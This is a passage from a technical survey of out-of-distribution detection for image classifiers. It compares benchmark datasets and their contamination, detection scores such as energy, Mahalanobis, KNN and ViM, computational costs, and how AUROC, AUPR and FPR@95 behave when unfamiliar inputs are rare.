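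They measured the effect by testing a transformer before and after removing the ID images. They used FPR@95, which here means the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. On Species, FPR@95 fell by about 26 percentage points for the softmax score and 33 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by about 20 and 26 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore made both methods look worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them.

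Contamination also lowers AUROC. If 41.6% of SSB-hard really is ID data, and a perfect detector ranks these images like any other ID images, its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or about 79%. Contamination may therefore account for some of the difficulty that places SSB-hard in the near-OOD group. It can't explain the whole group's difficulty, since NINCO is also hard and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in it.

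Their definition of contamination is strict, however, because an image counts as OOD only if it contains no ID object, even in the background. Many users would want a warning about the flying fox even though the image also contains oranges, because the classifier's answer ignores the main subject. The case for removing the hayfields is much stronger, but the published rates don't separate the two kinds of contamination.

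Relabelling classes is an alternative to deleting images. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) combined ImageNet with Places365 and labelled each class ID or OOD by how similar its meaning was to the training data. This similarity can be judged in several ways, and the choice affected the detectors' measured performance.

### Two attempts at a clean test set

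Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the contaminated datasets. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species, and compared each with the definitions of the ImageNet classes. They excluded any class that fitted a keyword in an ImageNet label. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one ImageNet label includes the word "orangutan", even though the scientific name in that label refers only to the Bornean species.

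They then inspected every image themselves and discarded it if an ID object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, they displayed a transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They probably caught ID objects more reliably when the predictions included them.

Dividing the dataset into classes shows failures that an average would hide. The best detector in their study, a transformer combined with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as ID images, often as the ImageNet class "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't choose the classes at random, and they say they couldn't have, because there is no way to sample from everything a deployed system might meet. They recommend reporting the results for each class so that readers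 can look up the inputs that matter to them.

NINCO also includes 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as familiar. The Mahalanobis score and two related methods each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image, although a black rectangle looks nothing like a photograph of a dog. Images that look very unfamiliar to a person can therefore still be hard for a detector, and a camera with a blocked lens could easily produce a black one.

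The images in NINCO come from different sources than ImageNet's, so they may differ in appearance as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) consider this a weakness, so for *ImageNet-OOD* they drew all their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet, and concentrated on removing classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

They started by deleting the ImageNet-1K classes and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also deleted all living things, since WordNet classifies these inconsistently and doesn't list cattle under "herbivore". They then removed classes that could fall within a broader category the classifier had learned. A classifier might only have learned to tell animals from vehicles, for example, in which case "cat" would count as a familiar class. They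 spent 20 hours selecting from the remaining classes by eye and another six hours checking the images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Seven detectors were run on networks with random weights to check whether crude visual features were enough to tell the ImageNet-OOD images from ImageNet. An untrained network has no familiar data, so its scores should not separate ImageNet from anything else. ImageNet-OOD passed this check, with an AUROC of around 50%, but blurred ImageNet pictures failed because the detectors flagged them as OOD.

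On ImageNet-OOD, several newer methods lost their advantage over the softmax score. Averaged over 13 networks, softmax had an AUROC of 84.6% on OpenImage-O, compared with 88.9% for ViM and 90.1% for ASH. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing its score. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax and ViM both scored 79.8%, ASH scored 79.5%, and the best of the nine methods was less than one point ahead of softmax.

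Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that recent detectors react more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In one example, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still identified with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%. By the softmax score, the zoomed version was still more familiar than 95% of them.

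A broader comparison supports this. It grouped images from ImageNet-OOD and from a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes by their distance from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. ViM and two other recent methods detected the renditions more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, even at similar distances.

The result is limited to 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM and the Mahalanobis score clearly beat softmax with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although few methods beat it consistently on all networks. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals or plants, so it can't show whether a detector distinguishes a fur seal from a sea lion. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD each avoid one source of error but are open to another, so doing well on both is stronger evidence for a method than doing well on only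 one.

### Difficulty levels made for each model

Galil and colleagues wanted to replace the two groups, near and far, with a scale from 0 to 10. They avoided the bias of ImageNet-O by building a separate test for each combination of classifier and detection score. Their procedure starts with the ImageNet-21K classes that remain after they remove overlaps. For each class y, it computes the average confidence that the model assigns to a sample of 150 images:

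s(y) = (1/150) Σ κ(x)

κ(x) is the confidence for image x, usually the largest softmax probability. A high s(y) means the model tends to mistake the class for a familiar one. The procedure sorts the classes by s(y) and slides a window of 1,000 classes along the list. It selects 11 windows as difficulty levels, from the easiest to the hardest, with level 5 at the median. The test uses 50 other images from each class.

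Performance fell steadily as the level rose and was close to chance for all 525 classifiers at level 10. Galil and colleagues argue that users can choose the level that suits their application. An entertainment app might only need good results at the median level, while a medical system should work at the hardest.

OpenOOD v1.5 raises two objections to this tailored test. Building it requires running each model on almost all of ImageNet-21K, which takes a lot of computing time. More importantly, level 5 for one method does not contain the same images as level 5 for another, so their scores are hard to compare. Galil and colleagues accept the tailoring because any fixed set of hard images favors some models over others. The second objection seems decisive for a leaderboard, but a tailored test is arguably more useful to a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to know its weak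 points. OpenOOD's own division of the ImageNet datasets also relies on measured difficulty, but it is the same for every method.

Contamination may be a more serious problem for the scale than either objection. A model should give high confidence to images that show ID classes, so the procedure would tend to place contaminated classes at the hardest levels. Galil and colleagues removed many overlapping classes, such as "pool table", which usually appears with the ImageNet class "pool ball". But Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in 38.2% of the images, including pictures of orange trees. Some of the near-chance results at level 10 could therefore come from models correctly recognizing ID objects.

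Other cases depend on the user's purpose. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet class, and every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Galil and colleagues keep such species by default but let users exclude them. An entomologist would want the detector to reject a viceroy, while someone who sorts holiday photographs might accept the monarch label.

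### Medical images

The distinction between new content and new appearance is even harder to apply in medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapted OpenOOD to this field with 14 datasets in three benchmarks. The ID data are tissue slides with dividing cells, videos of gallbladder operations, and brain scans.

The brain-scan classifier distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on MRI scans. A CT scan of the same patient has the same label, so under OpenOOD's rules it is a known class with a changed appearance, and the detector should accept it. But CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly, and a classifier trained on MRI may not work on CT scans. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore classify CT scans as near-OOD. They put a dataset in this category if its context differs so much that one can reasonably expect unreliable classification. This definition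 is closer to what a hospital needs, but it depends on someone's estimate of when the classifier will fail.

They also removed clues unrelated to the intended shift. In the surgical benchmark, the videos in one near-OOD dataset show different instruments but also have a black border around the picture, so the border was cropped out. In the brain-scan benchmark, they discarded scans of stroke and tumor patients if the diseased area lay outside the central part of the brain that the test uses. Those scans would have counted as OOD even though the part used showed nothing unfamiliar, which is the reverse of the contamination in the ImageNet datasets.

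Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc methods, which compute their scores from an already trained classifier. They found that conclusions from natural-image benchmarks did not carry over to medical images, and they warn that a method chosen for its results on natural images is likely to do less well on medical ones. Because the medical benchmarks differ from OpenOOD in both image type and the definition of near-OOD, the overall result does not show how much each difference contributed.

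## Turning each field's methods into comparable scores

Detection methods produce outputs as different as probabilities, distances, reconstruction errors and disagreements among networks. A benchmark can compare them because it needs only one number per image from each method, the detection score S(x). The detector labels an image x OOD if S(x) < λ, where λ is a threshold.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change it. The sign of the scores is a convention. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that triggers when the negative of the largest softmax probability exceeds a threshold, which is the usual softmax detector with its sign reversed. In the formulas below, a higher S(x) means a more familiar image unless stated otherwise.

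### Scores from the classifier's output

The oldest of these scores is the largest softmax probability:

S(x) = max_k p(class k)

This score takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried measuring how far the full set of probabilities is from uniform, and the results were very similar to those from the largest probability. According to *Igeood* (2022), the score's main weakness is that softmax outputs are usually "spiky", with most of the probability on one class, which makes it hard to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

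Two later scores skip the softmax and use the logits z directly. One is simply the largest logit:

S(x) = max_k z_k

The other is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They took it from energy-based models, which assign a low energy to data like the training data and a high energy to other data. For a classifier, they define the energy as

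E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

and use S(x) = −E(x) as the detection score. T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so any existing classifier can supply it. With T = 1, the score is never lower than the largest logit, and it exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

These scores can disagree about which of two images is more familiar. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits below.

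| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.876 | 0.909 |
| Largest softmax probability, logits divided by 1,000 | 0.3341 | 0.3340 |
| Largest logit | 6 | 3 |
| Energy score | 6.13 | 3.09 |

B is more familiar by the softmax score, but A is more familiar by the largest logit and the energy score. Liu and colleagues derive an identity that explains the reversal:

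log max_k p(class k) = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logarithm of the softmax score is the largest logit minus the energy score. For A this is 6 − 6.13 = −0.13, and for B it is 3 − 3.09 = −0.09. Both terms are much larger for A, but the subtraction cancels most of that difference, and the result depends only on the gaps between logits. The second-largest logit is two below the largest in A and three below in B, so B gets the higher softmax score.

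The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits. If A's logits were 106, 104 and 101, its probabilities would be the same. The softmax also compresses large gaps, because a probability cannot exceed one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The overall level helps only if it tends to be higher for familiar images. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes it so, because the loss pushes up the logit of the correct class, which dominates the energy score. But the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit of an image raises the energy score by 10 without changing the loss. Since the loss does not directly fix the level, only experiments can show whether the level helps distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar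 ones.

Wang and colleagues found that familiar images produced longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of bird species. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so longer features generally mean larger logits. They suggest that this is why the largest logit and the energy score did well in their comparison.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the scores. On ImageNet-200, this reduced the AUROC of the energy score from 87.5% to 64.9% but hardly changed that of the softmax score. On CIFAR-10, the same step raised the average AUROC of seven scores from 87.1% to 91.3%. Feature length thus helps on ImageNet-200 and seems to be mostly noise on CIFAR-10, so neither A nor B is the more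 familiar input in general.

### Temperature and curvature

Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax can also reverse the order of A and B. For a high temperature T and K classes, the largest probability is approximately

(1/K) × [1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T]

The score now ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, which is 2.33 for A and 2 for B. A's score exceeds B's once the temperature rises somewhat above 2.

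ODIN uses a temperature of this kind. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies found that ODIN works mainly because the temperature brings the softmax score closer to the logits, and this finding led to methods that use the largest logit directly. The temperature does this only partly, because adding 100 to every logit still leaves the softmax score unchanged.

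The full version of ODIN also changes the image slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_k p(class k))

Here ε sets the size of the change to each pixel. The method relies on confidence rising more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It requires a backward pass to find the direction of the change and another forward pass to compute the score, and the user has to choose ε and the temperature.

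Plain temperature scaling normally uses a temperature chosen for calibration, but for OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues picked the one with the best detection AUROC on validation data.

Park and colleagues continued this line of work in 2026 with a score called FOLD. It measures how sharply the log-sum-exp in the energy formula curves as the features change. They first shorten the feature vector h, dividing it by its length raised to a power α, and then add up the curvature in every direction. Because the last layer is linear, the result simplifies to

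FOLD(x) = Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖²

where w_k is the vector of last-layer weights for class k, p_k is the probability computed from the shortened features, and w̄ is the average of the weight vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Here a higher value means a less familiar image.

FOLD is close to zero if one class has nearly all the probability. If two classes share it, the value depends on how different their weight vectors are. An image whose probability is split between dog and cat would probably get a lower value than one whose probability is split in the same proportions between dog and car, whereas the largest softmax probability would be the same for both.

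The weakness is that the best α varies by dataset. It is near 1 on CIFAR and about 0.2 on ImageNet. To choose α without OOD images, Park and colleagues take familiar images and delete the logit of the correct class, which imitates an image of an unknown class. They then select the α that best separates the altered outputs from the originals. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, this automatic choice gave somewhat worse results than their fixed setting.

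### Distances between features

A network's features contain more information than its logits. The Mahalanobis score uses these features to measure an input's distance to the nearest class average. Points with the same score form an ellipsoid around each average, so the score works best if the classes form roughly Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that features in deep networks may not have this structure.

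The relative Mahalanobis score corrects for variation that is common to all images. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, and subtracts the distance to this background:

S(x) = −min_k [M_k(x) − M_0(x)]

M_k(x) and M_0(x) are the squared Mahalanobis distances from x to the average of class k and to the overall average. Suppose an overexposed photograph of a dog has a distance of 30 to the dog class and 25 to the overall average, while a photograph of a raccoon has distances of 20 and 8. Under the ordinary score, M_k(x), the raccoon looks more familiar because 20 is less than 30. The relative score, M_k(x) − M_0(x), is 5 for the dog and 12 for the raccoon, so the dog looks more familiar. This correction still assumes that Gaussians describe the features well, and it requires a second covariance matrix.

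KNN makes no such assumption. It stores the feature vectors of the training images, scales them to length one, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector:

S(x) = −‖u(x) − u_(k)‖

Here u(x) is the scaled feature vector of the new image and u_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. This score can handle clusters of any shape, such as a dog class that splits into puppies and adult dogs, but the detector has to store and search a collection of features that grows with the training set. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, updating the detector usually means maintaining an index of all the stored features.

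ViM combines features with logits. The training features mostly lie near a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. For each new image, ViM splits the feature vector into a part inside this subspace and a residual r(x) outside it. It treats the length of the residual as the logit of an additional "unknown" class. Its ranking is the same as that of

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α‖r(x)‖

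which is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. The constant α brings the residual to the same scale as the logits. An image can therefore lose points for features that the classifier would have ignored. That includes features that reflect only an unusual appearance, as with the zoomed-in ostrich.

Yahiaoui and colleagues sought a compromise between fitting a simple shape to each class and storing every image. They started from an earlier method that groups each class's training images into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, spanning the lowest to the highest value of every monitored quantity. That method was hard to compare with other detectors because it gave only a yes-or-no answer, depending on whether a new image fell inside a box.

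Their version, BBAS, turns this answer into a score by counting how many bounds the image exceeds:

BBAS(x) = min over clusters c of the predicted class [number of quantities i with φ_i(x) < L_c,i or φ_i(x) > U_c,i]

L and U are the lower and upper bounds, and φ_i(x) is the i-th monitored quantity, such as the share of an image region where a particular network filter is active. A score of zero means the image fits into at least one box, and higher scores mean less familiar images. The bounds depend on the most extreme training images, so a single mislabelled picture can stretch a box. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. This version of the count treats a value just outside a bound the same as one far outside it.

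### Methods that alter the activations

ReAct and ASH change the features and then usually compute the energy score from the result. ReAct caps every feature at a constant c:

h′_i = min(h_i, c)

Capping activations at a value c is based on the idea that unfamiliar images often produce a few extremely large activations, which push up the logits and make the image look familiar. With c = 2, the features (1, 1, 8) become (1, 1, 2), while (1, 2, 1) stays the same. The developer usually sets c so that it affects only a small share of the activations on training images. If c is too low, capping also removes evidence for the known classes.

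ASH instead removes an image's weaker activations in a late layer. It picks a high percentile of that image's activations, such as the 90th, sets everything below it to zero, and simplifies or rescales the rest. The intuition is that a few strong activations are enough to recognize a familiar object, while the many weak ones mainly add noise.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since ReAct trims the largest activations and ASH keeps them. Both methods can raise detection scores on ImageNet, so neither explanation is likely to be complete. Zhang and colleagues found that both methods worked much worse on transformers than on a ResNet-50, and suspect the reason is that most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks.

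### Two translations from open-set recognition

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a finished classifier. For each known class, it averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances from this average. For a new image, the distribution gives a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is high if the image is unusually far from class k. OpenMax moves that share of each logit to the unknown class:

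z′_k = z_k (1 − w_k), z′_unknown = Σ_k z_k w_k

After a softmax over all the classes, including the new one, the detection score is one minus the probability of "unknown".

Suppose input A, with logits of 6, 4 and 1, has weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The new logits are 3, 3.2 and 1, and the unknown class gets 3.8, or a probability of 49%. The highest-scoring known class has also changed from the first to the second, so the correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the first version of OpenOOD, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 56.1% with OpenMax, compared with 77.1% for the softmax baseline. Version 1.5 lists the same accuracy for both. A developer can avoid the loss by using OpenMax only for detection and keeping the classifier's original answer.

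ARPL, another open-set method, trains the network with reciprocal points. Each known class has one, and it represents everything that does not belong to the class. The probability of a class rises with the distance d from its reciprocal point r_k:

p(class k) = exp(d(h, r_k)) / Σ_j exp(d(h, r_j))

A dog should be far from the "not dog" reciprocal point, while a raccoon should be fairly close to all the reciprocal points.

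Wang and colleagues observe that the reciprocal points can serve as an ordinary linear layer. The distances then replace the logits, and a researcher can compute the softmax score, the largest logit or the energy score from them. ARPL requires training a new network, which can reduce accuracy on the known classes. In version 1.5, ARPL had an accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training.

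### Anomaly detectors with merged classes

Anomaly detectors need no translation of their scores, but on the classification benchmarks they have to treat all the ID classes as one.

Deep SVDD's network φ pulls normal images towards one point c, so the score is the negative squared distance to it:

S(x) = −‖φ(x) − c‖²

This makes sense when the training images all show one kind of screw, but if they show dogs, cats and cars, it forces the network to suppress the differences between those classes. Those differences are the features most likely to help detect that a raccoon belongs to none of them.

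CutPaste creates artificial anomalies by cutting a patch out of a normal image and pasting it back elsewhere. A network learns to distinguish the altered images from the originals, and the detector then estimates how common a new image's features are among normal images. DRAEM also trains on artificial defects. One part reconstructs the image without the defect, and another compares the reconstruction with the original to find what changed. Both methods are well suited to scratches and stains, which interrupt an otherwise regular picture. An ordinary photograph of a raccoon has no such interruption, so these methods can detect it only if what they learned carries over to whole objects.

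PatchCore stores features of small patches from normal images and looks up the nearest match for each patch of a new image. The patch with the worst match determines the score:

S(x) = −max over patches p [distance from p to its nearest stored patch]

PatchCore and DRAEM can produce a map showing where a defect is. Reducing this map to one number loses the location, which a factory inspector may need as much as the alarm. None of OpenOOD's three main metrics measures whether a detector located the defect correctly. Location matters less when the image shows an unfamiliar object, such as a raccoon, because no particular part of the image is wrong.

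Merging the classes also makes the normal data far larger than these methods were designed for. An MVTec-AD category averages about 240 images for training and validation, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. This probably explains why PatchCore reached the time limit on every benchmark outside its own field.

### Averages over several predictions

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce several sets of probabilities for each image. The simplest way to obtain a detection score is to average the M predictions and take the largest probability:

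S(x) = max_k (1/M) Σ_m p_m(class k)

This discards much of the reason for using several networks, because ten undecided networks can have the same average as ten that confidently disagree.

A measure of disagreement can tell them apart:

I(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest for uniform probabilities. If all ten networks give dog and cat 50% each, I(x) is 0. If five assign 95% to dog and the other five assign 95% to cat, I(x) is about 0.49. A higher I(x) means a less familiar image. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same confident mistake about a raccoon, which leaves I(x) low.

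An ensemble of M networks takes M times as long to train and to run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, but it still requires M predictions per image and a network with dropout.

### Methods that change the training

Most of the remaining methods produce a different classifier rather than a new score. That classifier still needs a score, so an entry in a benchmark table is often a pair, such as a training method with the softmax score. Wang and colleagues therefore list scoring rules and training strategies separately, which makes it easier to see whether the score or the training accounts for a good result.

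LogitNorm addresses overconfidence during training. If a network already classifies an image correctly, it can reduce its loss further by multiplying all the logits by a constant, without learning anything new about the image. LogitNorm removes this option by dividing the logit vector by its length:

loss = −log softmax(z / (τ‖z‖))_y

Here y is the correct class and τ is a temperature. The network can now reduce its loss only by changing the relative sizes of the logits. The energy score relies on large logits for familiar images, but LogitNorm changes the network as well as the score, so the information about familiarity may end up somewhere other than in the size of the logits. LogitNorm requires retraining, so anyone who has only a finished classifier can't use it.

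PixMix changes the training images instead of the loss. It blends each image with other pictures, such as fractals, while keeping the original label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety encourages a network to rely more on the object's own features and less on accidental patterns that unfamiliar images might share. PixMix doesn't train the network on examples labelled "unknown", so it doesn't directly control how the network responds to them.

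Outlier exposure does show such examples. It adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = average over ID images [−log p(y | x)] + λ · average over outliers [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)]

The second term, weighted by λ, is lowest when the network assigns the same probability to each of the K classes. A network trained this way should give a low softmax score to images that resemble the outliers. How well this generalizes to other images depends on which outliers the developer supplies.

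Uniform probabilities do not determine the level of the logits. The logits (9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0) both give each class a third, but their energy scores are 10.1 and 1.1. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed another term, which sets limits on the energy itself:

L_energy = average over ID images [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + average over outliers [max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

The energy loss used by Liu and colleagues penalizes in-distribution (ID) images with an energy above m_in and outliers with an energy below m_out, which opens a gap between the two groups if m_in is lower than m_out. The developer has to choose both limits as well as the outliers. Liu and colleagues applied the loss by training an existing classifier for ten more passes through the ID training data. They also tried a version with a single margin between the groups, but found training less stable because the energies kept drifting.

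### Time and memory

Yang and colleagues recorded how long each method took on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The table shows some of these times and what each method adds to an ordinary classifier.

| Method | What it adds | Time on CIFAR-100 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | Nothing | 77 |
| Temperature scaling | One constant | 33 |
| KNN | Stored training features and a search | 85 |
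| ODIN | A backward pass and another forward pass | 267 |
| OpenMax | Average logits and a Weibull fit for each class | 473 |
| Mahalanobis score | Class averages and a covariance matrix | 1,113 |
| Deep SVDD | A separate network | 1,254 |
| ARPL | Retraining with reciprocal points | 3,467 |
| DRAEM | Separate networks for reconstruction and comparison | 4,452 |
| PixMix | Retraining on blended images | 4,537 |
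| Outlier exposure | Retraining with outliers | 8,122 |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks | 15,380 |
| PatchCore | Stored patch features and a search | More than 172,800 |

Small differences in these times mean little, since temperature scaling took less than half as long as the softmax score even though it does the same computation plus one division. Yang and colleagues also excluded classifier training time for methods that can use an existing classifier. The ensemble took 200 times as long as the softmax score by this count, but the gap would be much smaller if the time to train the first classifier were included. PixMix, which trains a single network, took about 30% as long as the ensemble.

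Training happens once, but a score must be computed for every image. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues measured how long this takes on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, excluding data loading. The softmax score, the largest logit and ReAct added little to the network's normal running time. KNN and ASH were among the methods that could increase it by orders of magnitude.

KNN gets slower as the training set grows. On CIFAR-100, it compares each image with at most 50,000 stored vectors of 512 numbers, the feature length of a ResNet-18. If it stores every ImageNet training image, it searches about 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which takes roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic. The early CIFAR-100 result, in which KNN was almost as fast as the softmax score, is therefore a poor guide to its speed on a large dataset.

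The result for ASH is harder to explain, because ASH only has to find a percentile and change some activations. Park and colleagues measured running times on a newer graphics processor and found that FOLD combined with ASH was about as fast as an ordinary forward pass, so ASH's slowness in version 1.5 may reflect the implementation more than the method. They also timed preparation and use separately. ViM was slow mainly to prepare, while KNN and the relative Mahalanobis score were slow at both stages.

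Memory can be a constraint too. Storing 1.2 million ResNet-50 feature vectors takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis detector can discard the features once it has computed its 1,000 class averages and one covariance matrix, which take up only about 25 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list it with KNN among the methods that need the ID features and therefore a lot of space.

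Stored features also create a privacy risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods such as KNN, which rely on representations of the training images, are vulnerable to attacks that try to recover private information. A hospital that shares a KNN detector would also be sharing data derived from its patients' scans. It could avoid this by using a score computed from the logits alone.

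## Measuring a detector: ranking, thresholds and base rates

OpenOOD mainly uses AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 to summarize a detector's scores on thousands of test images. To see how these metrics work, suppose a detector gives five ID inputs familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five OOD inputs scores of 0.85, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Three measures on ten inputs

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls. An easier way to get the same area is to count the pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input scores higher. The ID input at 0.9 scores higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. That makes 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 76%. A tie would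 count as half a pair.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it requires choosing one class as positive. Recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of the inputs it labels positive that are positive. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive input. If ID is the positive class, the ranking starts from the highest score, and the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, which average 76.8%. If OOD is positive, it starts from the lowest score, and the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/9, which average 82.1%.

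FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. With five inputs per class, it must identify all five. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept every input that scores 0.3 or higher, which includes 3 of the 5 OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 60%. If OOD is the positive class, it must flag every input that scores 0.85 or lower, which includes 4 of the 5 ID inputs, so FPR@95 is 80%.

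### Which class is positive

The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect the other two measures. Yang and colleagues treated ID as positive in the first version of OpenOOD, while Zhang and colleagues followed the machine-learning convention in version 1.5 and treated the anomalous class as positive. The same detector could therefore have an FPR@95 of 60% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

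The wider literature is just as divided over which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN, treats ID as positive for FPR@95. Two papers from May 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts accepted OOD inputs as false positives, while *What Information Matters?* counts flagged ID inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class but define FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would always be 5%, so they presumably mean the share of OOD images accepted.

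Treating ID as the positive class lets a developer set the threshold using ID data alone. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of all OOD inputs would require knowing what those inputs will be. For a safety-critical system, however, the share of OOD inputs caught may matter more than the share of ID inputs accepted.

"Detection error" is ambiguous too. The ODIN paper measures it at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, whereas *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* uses the lowest error across all thresholds. If both classes are weighted equally, the error on the ten inputs is 30% by the ODIN definition and 20% by the other.

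### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of OOD inputs than a deployed system would receive. On the ImageNet-1K benchmark, the OOD dataset SSB-hard alone has more images than the ID test set. Suppose a deployed system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A threshold that keeps 95% of the ID inputs produces 4,995 false alarms. If it also catches 40 of the OOD inputs, a person checking the alarms goes through about 125 false ones for each real one.

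The share of real alarms is the precision with OOD as the positive class:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of OOD inputs, r is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise precision only to 2% if f stayed at 5%. If the detector catches 40 OOD inputs, it can flag only 40 of the 99,900 ID inputs, or 0.04%, for half its alarms to be real. Values of f from 0 to 0.04% cover so little of the ROC curve that they can contribute at most 0.04 percentage points to AUROC.

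*What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommends AUPR for such cases. But AUPR depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test set, which may be very different from the mix in use. The table shows how the ten-input example changes if each ID score occurs ten times.

| Measure | 5 ID and 5 OOD inputs | 50 ID and 5 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
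| AUROC | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| AUPR, ID positive | 76.8% | 96.8% |
| AUPR, OOD positive | 82.1% | 52.6% |
| FPR@95, ID positive | 60% | 60% |
| FPR@95, OOD positive | 80% | 80% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of positive inputs, so chance would give about 91% in the second column, and the 96.8% there is less impressive than it looks.

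The size of a benchmark dataset has the same effect. A detector that flags 5% of the ImageNet-1K test images and 40% of OOD images would have a precision of 90% on SSB-hard but 51% on NINCO, only because SSB-hard is larger.

Gutbrod and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUPR, which avoids choosing a positive class but still depends on the mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs. A benchmark's designers can't know the right share for every application, but if they publish r at several values of f, users can put their own π into the formula.

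### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues' open space risk is a ratio of volumes in the feature space. Zhang and colleagues replace the volumes with probabilities in OpenOOD v1.5:

R_O(f) = ∫∫ f(x) p_OOD(x, y) dx dy / [∫∫ f(x) p_OOD(x, y) dx dy + ∫∫ f(x) p_ID(x, y) dx dy]

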